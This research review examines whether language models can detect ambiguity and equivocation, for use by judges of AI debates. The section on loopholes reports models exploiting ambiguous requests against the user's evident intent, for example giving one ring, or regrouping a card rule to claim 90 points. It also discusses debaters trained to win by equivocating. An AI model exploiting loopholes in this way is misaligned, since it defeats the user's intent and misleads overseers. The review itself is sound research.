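A model may represent an ambiguity internally and still give the wrong answer when asked about it. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 and Gemma. From the fifth layer on, a probe applied at the last noun or the final punctuation mark distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones with at least 90% accuracy. The two models had scored 46% and 53% when asked directly about ambiguities of this kind.

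The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence. In most of these, the last noun determines whether the sentence is ambiguous. A probe could therefore do well just by learning which nouns name things people can look through, which wouldn't help with the iceberg example.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (September 2025) covers more varied material. It used probes trained on two question sets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, to test whether a handful of neurons carried enough information to detect ambiguous questions, and found strong signals.

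A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, examined its use in November 2026. For each kind of ambiguity, they averaged a model's internal activations over ambiguous sentences from AmbiEnt and over their disambiguations, and took the difference as a direction for ambiguity. They then asked the model whether a sentence *s* was ambiguous and measured its leaning towards "yes":

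ψ(*s*) = log P(Yes | *s*) − log P(No | *s*)

Adding the direction to the model's activations should raise ψ, and subtracting it should lower ψ. In the lower-middle layers, the change in ψ was larger for ambiguous sentences than for disambiguated ones, so the direction did influence the model's judgment selectively, but the effect was weak.

Pushing a model in this direction doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In one example, a model first found no ambiguity in a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. With the direction added, it said the phrase was slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though "current" identifies one person. Nikas and colleagues mainly wanted to make models' confidence match their accuracy, and training based on these directions improved that match. They don't claim to have found how models represent ambiguity.

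Translation gives similar evidence without looking inside a model. Mo and colleagues had models translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times and measured how much the meanings varied. The meanings varied more for ambiguous sentences in every model. They also varied much more in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in versions trained to follow instructions. For example, one Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B chose the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. The instruction-trained version always chose the first, while the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-14B always chose the second. A judge using these two closely related assistants would get a consistent reading of the phrase from each, but the two readings would differ.

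These findings support Su and Cardie's suspicion that training suppresses signs of ambiguity. They may also give a detector a better signal than the model's own verdict. When a model's internals are inaccessible, another approach is to perturb the input, as in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026).

### When a second reading pays

Most of these experiments gave models no reason to look for ambiguity except an instruction to do so. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, August 2025) gave them an incentive to find it. In one scenario, a user asked for "some gold rings", and the model had to comply while keeping as many rings as it could. Giving the user one ring arguably complies, although the user probably wants more.

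Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single item in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more. When asked separately whether the user wanted one item or more than one, all four models answered correctly every time, so the models that gave only one item had understood the request.

This requires little insight into ambiguity, because a model only has to recognise that one ring satisfies the literal request. A card game in the same study was more demanding. Its rule gave a player 10 points if a card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The card was heart-shaped and black, with an H.

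| How to group the conditions | Does the card meet them? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| (Diamond and white) or H | Yes | 10 |
| Diamond and (white or H) | No | 90 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet first calculated that it would get 10 points. It then noted that it was supposed to get as many as possible, looked for another valid interpretation, found the second grouping and claimed 90 points.

The researchers also ran each case with the two scores swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 (always taking the worse result) to 100 (always taking the better one). The larger models generally scored above 50, so they were changing their reading to suit their goal. Claude scored highest, but all of them stayed far below 100. When the rule had only one possible outcome, Claude accepted it 93% of the time, so it was probably not simply ignoring the rules.

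A parallel test with tax law is harder to interpret. The models again tended to choose the reading that lowered the tax. But many also predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less, some citing the theory that high rates can reduce revenue, so they may have believed they were doing what the government wanted.

A model can choose the more advantageous reading only if it has both readings available, so these results show that models can recognise some ambiguity without being told to look for it. They don't show that this recognition is reliable, since even the best model missed many chances to exploit an ambiguity. Several small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained for long reasoning predicted the user's intent correctly and hardly exploited the ambiguities. Choi and colleagues point out that written reasoning that mentions two interpretations may not reflect how a model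 reached its answer.

This is worrying for debate, because a debater trained to win has the same kind of incentive as the card player, while the judge has no incentive to look for a second reading. A detector might look for ambiguity as a debater would, by identifying which reading someone would need to defend a claim and which they would need to build on it, rather than just judging whether the claim is ambiguous. None of these studies tested that approach.

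### How the question shapes the errors

| Study | Date | Newest models | Were they told to look for ambiguity? | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | June 2025 | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | Yes | False alarms |
| Choi and colleagues | August 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, but they could gain from it | Missed chances to exploit it |
| Shore and colleagues | September 2025 | o3 | Depends on the prompt | Misses without a warning; usually overcaution with one |
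| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Yes, and how many types | Confusing ambiguous wording with other types |
| Su and Cardie | May 2026 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 or 4.5 | Yes in one test, no in another | False alarms when asked; silence when not |
| Mo and colleagues | May 2026 | Qwen3 | Yes | Favouring one answer, often "yes" |
| Foster and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Overlooking ambiguity |
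| *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* | November 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | No in one test, yes in another | Wrong assumptions; needless questions when told to ask |

Models mostly miss ambiguity unless the prompt warns them about it, in which case they mostly over-report it. The warning therefore changes how readily a model reports ambiguity more than how well it can tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones. A high detection rate means little unless the same prompt has also been tried on clear sentences, preferably rewrites of the ambiguous ones.

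A non-exhaustive search found no study that measured both kinds of error on the leading models of late 2026. These models may well do better, given how much they have improved at other tasks, but nothing in the two studies from October and November suggests that the problem has disappeared. Running Su and Cardie's test on them would take little work or compute, since the questions and the prompt are public and each model would have to give only a few thousand short answers.

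## What it means when an answer changes under paraphrase

Models asked to look for ambiguity raise many false alarms, so researchers have also tried asking a model the same question in several wordings and checking whether its answer changes. An assistant to the judge of a debate could do this for every claim without defining ambiguity for the model. However, answers also change for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, so a flag is useful only if the judge knows how often ambiguity is the cause.

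### How often answers change

Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models often answered paraphrased factual questions inconsistently. Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 of them, using general-knowledge questions and maths problems from four benchmarks.

1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, following an instruction such as to reorder the clauses or use a polite tone.
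2. A filter kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions meant the same, and an entailment model checked that each followed from the other.

Five people then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgments matched the automatic ones in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

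For factual questions, graders labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A mismatch means the answer to the original wording got a different label from the most common label across all wordings. A conflict means the answers to at least two wordings got different labels. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority of wordings | Mismatches | Conflicts |
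|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The smallest models changed their answers most often. Qwen3-0.6B gave conflicting answers to over 47% of the GSM8K problems. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B was 16.9% accurate by either measure, but its answers to 23% of the questions didn't match. Paraphrasing turned some right answers into wrong ones and about as many wrong answers into right ones, so the changes didn't show in the average. Larger Qwen3 models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but they still changed some of their answers.

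These labels are a rough guide to ambiguity. Two different answers marked wrong get the same label, even if each is right on some reading that the benchmark doesn't cover. If a model answers one wording and declines to answer another, that counts as a conflict, though the model may have understood both the same way.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar rates in a larger study. They gave 34 models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, perhaps because some of the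 weakest chose the same option whatever the question.

Lunardi and colleagues did not check their paraphrases by hand. They argued that the paraphrases kept the original meaning because the number of distinct answers rose steadily with each one added. But paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce a steady rise.

Evidence on newer models is thin, and a non-exhaustive search found no large paraphrase test of the leading models of late 2026. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten scenarios. With only ten pairs, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points lower. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 by adding irrelevant text instead of rewording the question, and again the average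 stayed stable while many answers changed. The changes were not pure noise. When the researchers randomly split GPT-5.5's results in half, the changes in performance on each question correlated between the halves at 0.35 to 0.62, depending on the benchmark.

### Three causes of a changed answer

Suppose the judge's assistant asks a model, "Does the iceberg's displacement increase when the air escapes?" and the model answers "yes" to this wording but "no" to a paraphrase. There are three possible explanations.

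| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | The model took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one wording, and the ice with its trapped air in the other. |
| The paraphrase altered the meaning | The paraphrase asked what happens when the iceberg melts. |
| The model is unstable | The model took "the iceberg" to include the air both times, but got the physics right in only one wording. |

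A changed answer should lead to a warning about ambiguity only if it changed because the question is ambiguous. If the paraphrase altered the question's meaning, the change is not evidence about the debate. If the model gives unstable answers even when the meaning stays the same, the claim may be hard, which the judge might want to know, but this is no reason to suspect a debater of equivocating.

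Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can pass even strict checks. On GSM8K, human judgments disagreed with the automatic ones for 7.6% of pairs. Each problem had about eight paraphrases, so if 7.6% of paraphrases changed the question and the errors were independent, nearly half of the problems would have at least one bad paraphrase. Many of these changes would not affect the answer. But GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers to only 15% of these problems, so changes in meaning could explain a large part of its apparent inconsistency.

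Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The rate for Qwen3-0.6B, one of the least stable models, rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The stricter test also used slightly fewer paraphrases per problem, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that as models become more stable, bad paraphrases will account for a larger share of the remaining changes.

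Instability is easiest to see when the same question is repeated word for word. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, asking it each of 500 maths questions nine times. Its accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%, though a steady average could hide changes in individual answers. Their tests with reworded questions are harder to interpret, because each rewording came with a remark that put pressure on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 72.5% when the remark was "Think again", but from 80.4% to 50.0% when it was "You are wrong". This suggests that much of the effect came from the pressure rather than the new wording.

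Sometimes a paraphrase changes an answer's grade but not its meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording to rigid grading, which marked correct answers wrong if they used a synonym. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this by having four models grade each factual answer and requiring at least three to agree.

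The causes can also overlap. "Does the volume of ice under the water increase?" is a faithful paraphrase of one reading of the iceberg question, but it is a different question from the other reading.

### Paraphrasing can remove the ambiguity

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* raises an objection based on that overlap. A language model has to interpret a question before it can paraphrase it, and interpreting an ambiguous question usually means choosing one reading. The paraphrase then expresses only that reading. If every paraphrase expresses the same reading, the answers will agree and the question will look clear.

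The proposed remedy is to make small changes to the surface of the question without interpreting it. One version uses fixed rules, which a simple script can apply:

- replace a word with a synonym from a dictionary database
- expand or contract a phrase, such as "Who's" and "Who is"
- change "Who" to "Which person", or "How" to "By what means"
- add an opening such as "Hey so" or "According to the passage"

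Another version needs access to the model's internals. It finds the words that most affect the model's answer and alters only those.

The model answers the original question five times and each altered version once. An entailment model then estimates how closely each pair of the pooled answers agrees. The method uses these estimates to calculate a score that roughly counts the distinct groups of answers. For "Who played Annie?", the score is close to 1 if every answer names the same actress and close to 3 if the answers are divided among three. A high score suggests ambiguity. Pooling the answers from all the rules worked better than using any single rule.

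The researchers evaluated the scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common ambiguity is or on the score threshold for flagging a question.

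The researchers tested three models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of text questions and two sets of image questions, using related models for some of the image questions. The four baselines involved either asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous or measuring how much its answers to the original wording varied. The text-only averages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

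| Model | Fixed rules, all four sets | Influential words, all four sets | Best baseline, all four sets | Fixed rules, text only | Best baseline, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.641 | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.623 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.588 | 0.568 | 0.559 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.635 | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.545 |

Both versions beat every baseline on average, but the scores are weak. An AUROC of 0.63 means that the detector ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. If the scores of ambiguous and clear questions followed bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of the ambiguous questions would also mean flagging about 41% of the clear ones. The text results matter more for debate, and with fixed rules they were worse than the overall averages for all three models. On general-knowledge questions with a Wikipedia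 passage attached, Llama scored 0.501 and Gemma 0.516 under the fixed rules, which is practically chance. The researchers suggest that a long passage steers the model to one reading however the question is worded.

The evidence for the objection is more consistent, though the effects are mostly small. On one set of image questions, replacing the small edits with free paraphrases by a language model cut the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637, which is about what it was with no paraphrasing. The answers also varied less than they did without paraphrasing, as the objection predicts. In another test, a script and a language model each applied the same fixed rules. The script did better on all four sets, but by only 0.013 and 0.017 on the two sets of text questions.

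Surface edits can also remove an ambiguity by accident, just as a paraphrase would. The synonym rule replaces a word with a synonym for its most common sense. If the word is ambiguous, as "end" is in "the end of life", the synonym may fit only that sense. To check that their edits preserved meaning, the researchers measured the similarity between the original and altered inputs. For text questions they compared the whole input, including the passage, so a high similarity was almost guaranteed.

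### When settling on one reading helps

A paraphrase that keeps only one reading of a sentence is useful if the detector compares it with the original instead of comparing answers. The multilabel entailment method depends on such paraphrases. Comparing answers can also help, as long as different paraphrases keep different readings.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced such differences on purpose in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. For a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a language model wrote several clarifications, each naming a different country. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the question under each clarification, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed. On 200 general-knowledge questions, this method's AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.898 when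 human annotators did. The baselines scored between 0.536 and 0.554. These models are old, but the gap between 0.717 and 0.898 shows that the main difficulty was finding the possible readings, since comparing the answers worked well once the readings were available.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* cites this work as an example of the approach it criticises. But the criticism applies only if the clarifications miss a reading. The results with GPT-4's clarifications suggest that this can easily happen. Whether a paraphrase should preserve or resolve ambiguity depends on what the detector compares.

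| What the paraphrases do | If the detector compares answers | If it compares each paraphrase with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both readings | Ambiguity shows if the model sometimes takes one reading and sometimes the other | Ambiguity probably stays hidden |
| All settle on the same reading | Ambiguity is likely to stay hidden | Ambiguity shows if the entailment model recognises the other reading |
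| Settle on different readings | Ambiguity shows if the readings have different answers | Ambiguity shows if the entailment model recognises both readings |

In the iceberg debate, "Does the volume of ice under the water increase?" and "Does the total volume of ice and trapped air under the water increase?" have opposite answers. A model that got the physics right would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, which would expose the ambiguity. If a paraphrasing model produced ten versions of the first question and none of the second, every answer would be "yes" and the ambiguity would go undetected.

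### Why most changes would be false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the claims in a set of debates are ambiguous, and that paraphrasing changes a model's answer for 60% of the ambiguous claims and 20% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be as follows.

| | Ambiguous claims | Clear claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Answer stays the same | 40 | 720 | 760 |
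| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 claims whose answers change, 60 (25%) are ambiguous, compared with 10% of all claims and about 5% of those whose answers stay the same. A judge who treated every change as a sign of ambiguity would therefore be wrong three times out of four.

Making answers change less often on clear claims would help much more than catching more of the ambiguous ones. If answers changed for 90% of the ambiguous claims instead of 60%, 33% of the claims whose answers changed would be ambiguous. That share would be 57% if answers still changed for 60% of the ambiguous claims but for only 5% of the clear ones instead of 20%.

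The assumed 20% is realistic. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers to between 8% and 30% of the questions in each benchmark that Faghih and colleagues used, although some of those questions may have been ambiguous. The rate also depends on how many paraphrases the detector uses. If each paraphrase had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer to a clear question, at least one of eight paraphrases would change it 22% of the time. A detector should therefore base its flags on how the answers divide, and not flag a question whenever one answer differs.

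The example is optimistic compared with most of the results in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*. If the scores for ambiguous and clear claims follow bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of ambiguous claims while flagging only 20% of clear ones requires an AUROC of about 0.78. The paper's only higher result was Gemma's 0.790 on a set of image questions. The detector flagged 376 of the 540 ambiguous questions (70%) and 46 of the 180 clear ones (26%). Its precision was 89%, but only because three-quarters of the questions were ambiguous. If 10% had been ambiguous, the same rates would have given a precision of about 23%. The researchers also chose the threshold that worked best on these questions, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones.

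Twenty-two of those 46 false alarms came from questions that required the model to count things in a picture. The questions were clear, but the model couldn't count reliably.

### Separating ambiguity from instability

One way to reduce such false alarms is to fix the reading and ask again. If the answers still vary, ambiguity about that reading can't be the reason. Hou and colleagues expressed this as an equation:

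H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *C*) + H(*Y* | *C*)

Here *Y* is the model's answer and *C* is the clarification. H(*Y*), the entropy of the answers, measures how much they vary. I(*Y*; *C*) is the part of that variation that depends on which clarification the model received, and H(*Y* | *C*) is the average variation that remains under a single clarification.

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model always answers "yes" on one and "no" on the other. The total entropy of its answers is 1 bit, all of which comes from the choice of reading. Now suppose the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability on both readings. The total is again 1 bit, but none of it depends on the reading. A detector that measured only total entropy could not distinguish these cases.

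Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied questions to medical databases, such as "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" The count depends on whether "over 18" means the patient's age now or at diagnosis. They scored how similar each pair of readings and each pair of answers were, instead of sorting the answers into groups of identical ones. They then removed the part of the similarity between answers that the readings explained, and measured the variation in what was left.

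They first tested the method on two sets of 300 general-knowledge questions for which annotators had written out the possible readings. Each model answered three times under each reading, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for that reading. The researchers then looked at the cases where the answers varied most overall. In one set, accuracy was 56.6% where little variation remained after accounting for the readings, and 21.1% where a lot remained. In the other set, the figures were 46.8% and 13.3%. Accuracy therefore differed between cases with similar overall variation, depending on whether the answers varied mainly between readings or also within them.

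The method still predicted failures on individual questions poorly. Its AUROC was 0.627 on the first set, compared with 0.550 for the overall variation alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was only 0.533. The models in these tests also had the readings from the start, but a detector in a debate would not.

### Ambiguity that leaves the answer unchanged

An ambiguous question can also get the same answer every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models may choose one reading arbitrarily and keep to it, so their answers agree and they appear confident. Measures of Gemma 3 12B's uncertainty were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it got wrong.

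Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that two readings of a question can also have the same answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. A model that doesn't know the answer on either reading may also make the same guess for both. Similarly, a debate claim can be true on both readings but support the next step of the argument on only one. Comparing answers about whether the claim is true would not reveal this problem.

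Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. A model lists possible clarifications of a question, and a second step groups those that mean the same thing. The score depends on how many distinct readings remain and how evenly the clarifications are spread among them. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method had an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that compare answers. The improvement is small, but the method generated 4 to 26 times less text.

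Whether an answer changes also depends on what the model knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows about only one of the films will give the same answer to every paraphrase. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can give. They tested whether earlier ambiguity detectors could identify when a model could give two or more valid answers, and most did little better than chance.

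One method prompts a model several times to list all the plausible answers to a question. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question that should have only that answer, then answers the new version repeatedly. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives that answer to the new version. This removes many invented alternatives, especially from smaller models, but a model can also reliably give a false answer.

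A simpler approach, asking the model once to list every plausible answer, worked fairly well with GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested. On 100 carefully checked questions, it had an F1 score of 68.5%, compared with 61.8% for asking the original question 50 times and collecting the answers. It also did better on the other two datasets. For strong models, asking for the alternatives directly may therefore work better and take less compute than repeating the question.

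All of these answer-based methods need a model that can answer the question on each reading. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any reading that a model can identify but can't use to answer the question. For example, a model might identify that "the iceberg" could include the trapped air but be unable to work out what happens to the displacement on that reading. The method would then discard that reading, even though the judge needed to see it.

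## Whether models notice a term changing sense between steps

Asking whether a claim is ambiguous, or rewording it to see if the answer changes, tests one sentence at a time. An equivocation can pass both tests, as in the argument about death and happiness, where each premise is clear on its own. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the premises and ask whether "end" means the same thing in both.

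A flagging tool therefore most needs to be able to compare how a term is used in different steps. An ambiguity detector flags every sentence that a debater might exploit, even if nobody does, while a model that compared uses reliably would flag only the terms that had changed meaning. A limited search found no benchmark that tests this comparison across the steps of an argument, though one may exist. The available evidence comes from related tasks: comparing a word in two unrelated sentences, checking technical definitions, recognising fallacies, and sticking to a correct answer when someone argues against it.

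### Comparing a word in two sentences

The closest laboratory task is Word-in-Context, or WiC. A model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For a word *w* in contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂, the right answer is "true" if

sense(*w*, *c*₁) = sense(*w*, *c*₂)

and "false" otherwise. An older task, word sense disambiguation, gives the model one sentence and a list of dictionary senses to choose from. WiC provides no list, so the model must decide for itself how different two uses have to be before they count as different senses. For example, a sports club and a decision-making body that calls itself a club are both organised groups, but a model may treat them as two meanings of "club".

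*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two tasks using six open models, a large and a small one from each of the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families. One set of 2,798 sentence pairs used 20 words with clearly separate senses, such as "bank", "crane" and "seal". Another set of 1,185 pairs covered 924 words and used the finer sense distinctions of WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. In each set, the word had the same sense in both sentences for about half of the pairs. The table shows average accuracy when the models explained their reasoning before answering.

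| Task | Without a list of senses | With a list of senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense or not, clearly separate senses | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Same sense or not, fine distinctions | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Choosing the sense in one sentence, clearly separate senses | Not applicable | 92.7% |

The large DeepSeek model did best on the clearly separate senses, scoring 89.3% without a list and 96.1% with one. On the fine distinctions, it scored 75.2% and 77.4% respectively.

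Zhou and colleagues take the gap between 92.7% accuracy at identifying one use and 84.9% at comparing two as a sign that comparison is harder. But a comparison also gives a model two chances to make a mistake. A model that identifies each sense correctly 92.7% of the time will get both right only about 86% of the time. Five of the six models compared uses at least as well as this calculation would predict from their single-sentence scores. The exception was the small Mistral model, whose accuracy rose from 61.5% to 82.3% when it chose a sense for each sentence separately and a program checked whether the two choices matched. The large Llama and DeepSeek models did not improve with this method.

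The models' errors were mostly false alarms. When they reasoned without a list of senses, they recognised 93.5% of the pairs in which a term changed to a clearly separate sense, but also reported a change in 33.6% of the pairs where there was none. Suppose a debate has 100 pairs of nodes that share an important term, and the term changes meaning in two of them. At these rates, a detector would probably flag both, along with about 33 pairs in which the meaning stayed the same. Giving the models a list of senses cut the false-alarm rate to 26.2%.

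Some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Human annotators reviewed 140 of the models' errors on the fine distinctions and sided with the model in 76, though they had already read its explanation, which may have swayed them. In a sample of 120 errors on the clearly separate senses, they found 32 where the model's distinction was too fine and none where it was too coarse.

### When experts disagree about the answer

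Newer models choose dictionary senses very accurately. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models and found that the best one chose the right WordNet sense 95.6% of the time. The differences between the three leading model families were not statistically significant.

At this level, errors in the benchmark's labels can matter as much as errors by the models. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 items where versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed the existing label. They corrected 211 labels and removed 56 items with no agreed answer. The corrected labels make up 4.3% of the final set, almost the same as the best model's error rate of 4.4%. Before the corrections, correct answers to those items would have been marked wrong. The corrections may favour language models somewhat, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, because the lexicographers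 reviewed only labels that a language model had disputed.

The lexicographers also disagreed with each other. On the hard items, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.537, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Many of the disputes were over very small differences, such as WordNet's distinction between a week that starts on a Sunday and any period of seven days. When the researchers merged such senses into broader ones, the lexicographers agreed more and the models scored higher.

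These results are encouraging for a detector that identifies each sense separately and then compares them. If a model is right 95.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both senses right in 91% of pairs. The detector would then raise a false alarm on at most 9% of harmless pairs, far fewer than the older models did in the WiC tests. But this depends on having a list of the possible senses.

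### Shifts that dictionaries don't list

No dictionary lists the two readings of "the iceberg" that decided the physics debate. A model could correctly identify the dictionary sense of "iceberg" in each step, find that the senses match, and miss the equivocation.

Shifts in a debate often involve something other than a word's dictionary sense.

| What shifts | Example | One reading | Another reading |
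|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The engine didn't fail because of the cold." | The cold kept it from failing. | It failed for some other reason. |
| Reference | "The iceberg" | The ice alone | The ice and the trapped air |
| Technical definition | "Displacement" | The volume below the waterline | The water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside |

The readings of the first example differ in whether "not" applies to the failure or to its cause, and no single word changes its meaning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their 20 words with clearly separate senses leave out meanings that depend on a specialist field or on the surrounding discussion, both of which are common in debates.

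A word can also change dictionary sense harmlessly. In "The study took three years", "study" means an activity, and in "the study is forty pages long", it means a document. A debater can assert both without equivocating, as long as no inference requires the two to be the same thing. A same-sense test would flag this pair and miss the iceberg example. The single-reading test avoids both mistakes because it covers the inference as well as the words.

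### Definitions with a missing qualifier

Technical terms often have official definitions, so researchers can test whether a model notices when someone changes one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold did this with an international standard for software vocabulary in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026). They made a false version of each of 4,618 definitions, by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones, and asked models whether the true and false versions were correct. The models had to check a definition against their own knowledge rather than compare two uses of a term, but the deletions resemble what a debater does by leaving a term underspecified.

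| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Missing phrase caught | Replaced words caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66.8% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.1% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 83.7% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

Most of the models rejected nearly all the false definitions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the false definitions and 83.7% of the correct ones, so its verdict gave little information about whether a definition was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected fewer false definitions but was best at telling the two apart. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but no separate slot for the term. If the models weren't given the term, that could explain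 some of their rejections.

All the models accepted the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which were missing a phrase. One defined "conversational" as applying to a system in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", leaving out that the interaction is between the user and the system. Most readers would fill in that detail without noticing it was missing. Some deletions may also leave a definition less precise but still acceptable, so accepting a definition with a missing phrase isn't always a serious mistake.

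The models' explanations reveal more than the totals. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a primary element fails. In the false version, they stay inactive until "a failure occurs", with no mention of which element fails. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this version, but its explanation described the failure of the primary element. It had supplied the missing detail from its own knowledge and then judged the completed definition. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of "demand paging" that no longer specified where the computer moves the pages. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected.

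Filling gaps like this is usually helpful, but it could hide an equivocation. A model that checked the iceberg argument one step at a time might interpret "the iceberg" in whichever way made each step acceptable. It would then approve both steps, even though it had changed the term's meaning between them. A model with more background knowledge could be better at finding these favourable readings.

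Models can also notice a problem and disregard it. Ejaz and colleagues examined 50 false definitions that Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted. In 62% of cases, the model's explanation identified the error or at least touched on it.

### Recognising and naming the fallacy

Another way to test for equivocation is to show a model a whole argument and ask whether it is sound. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for 232 kinds of fallacy in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*. For each kind, they collected ten faulty reasoning steps and ten corrected ones, then asked models whether each step was correct. GPT-4 was right 83.0% of the time on the 15 fallacies that involve ambiguity, its lowest score in any of the nine categories. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, and guessing would score 50%. Each item was a single short step with its premises and conclusion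 marked, so the model could see both uses of a word together, whereas in a debate they may be several rounds apart.

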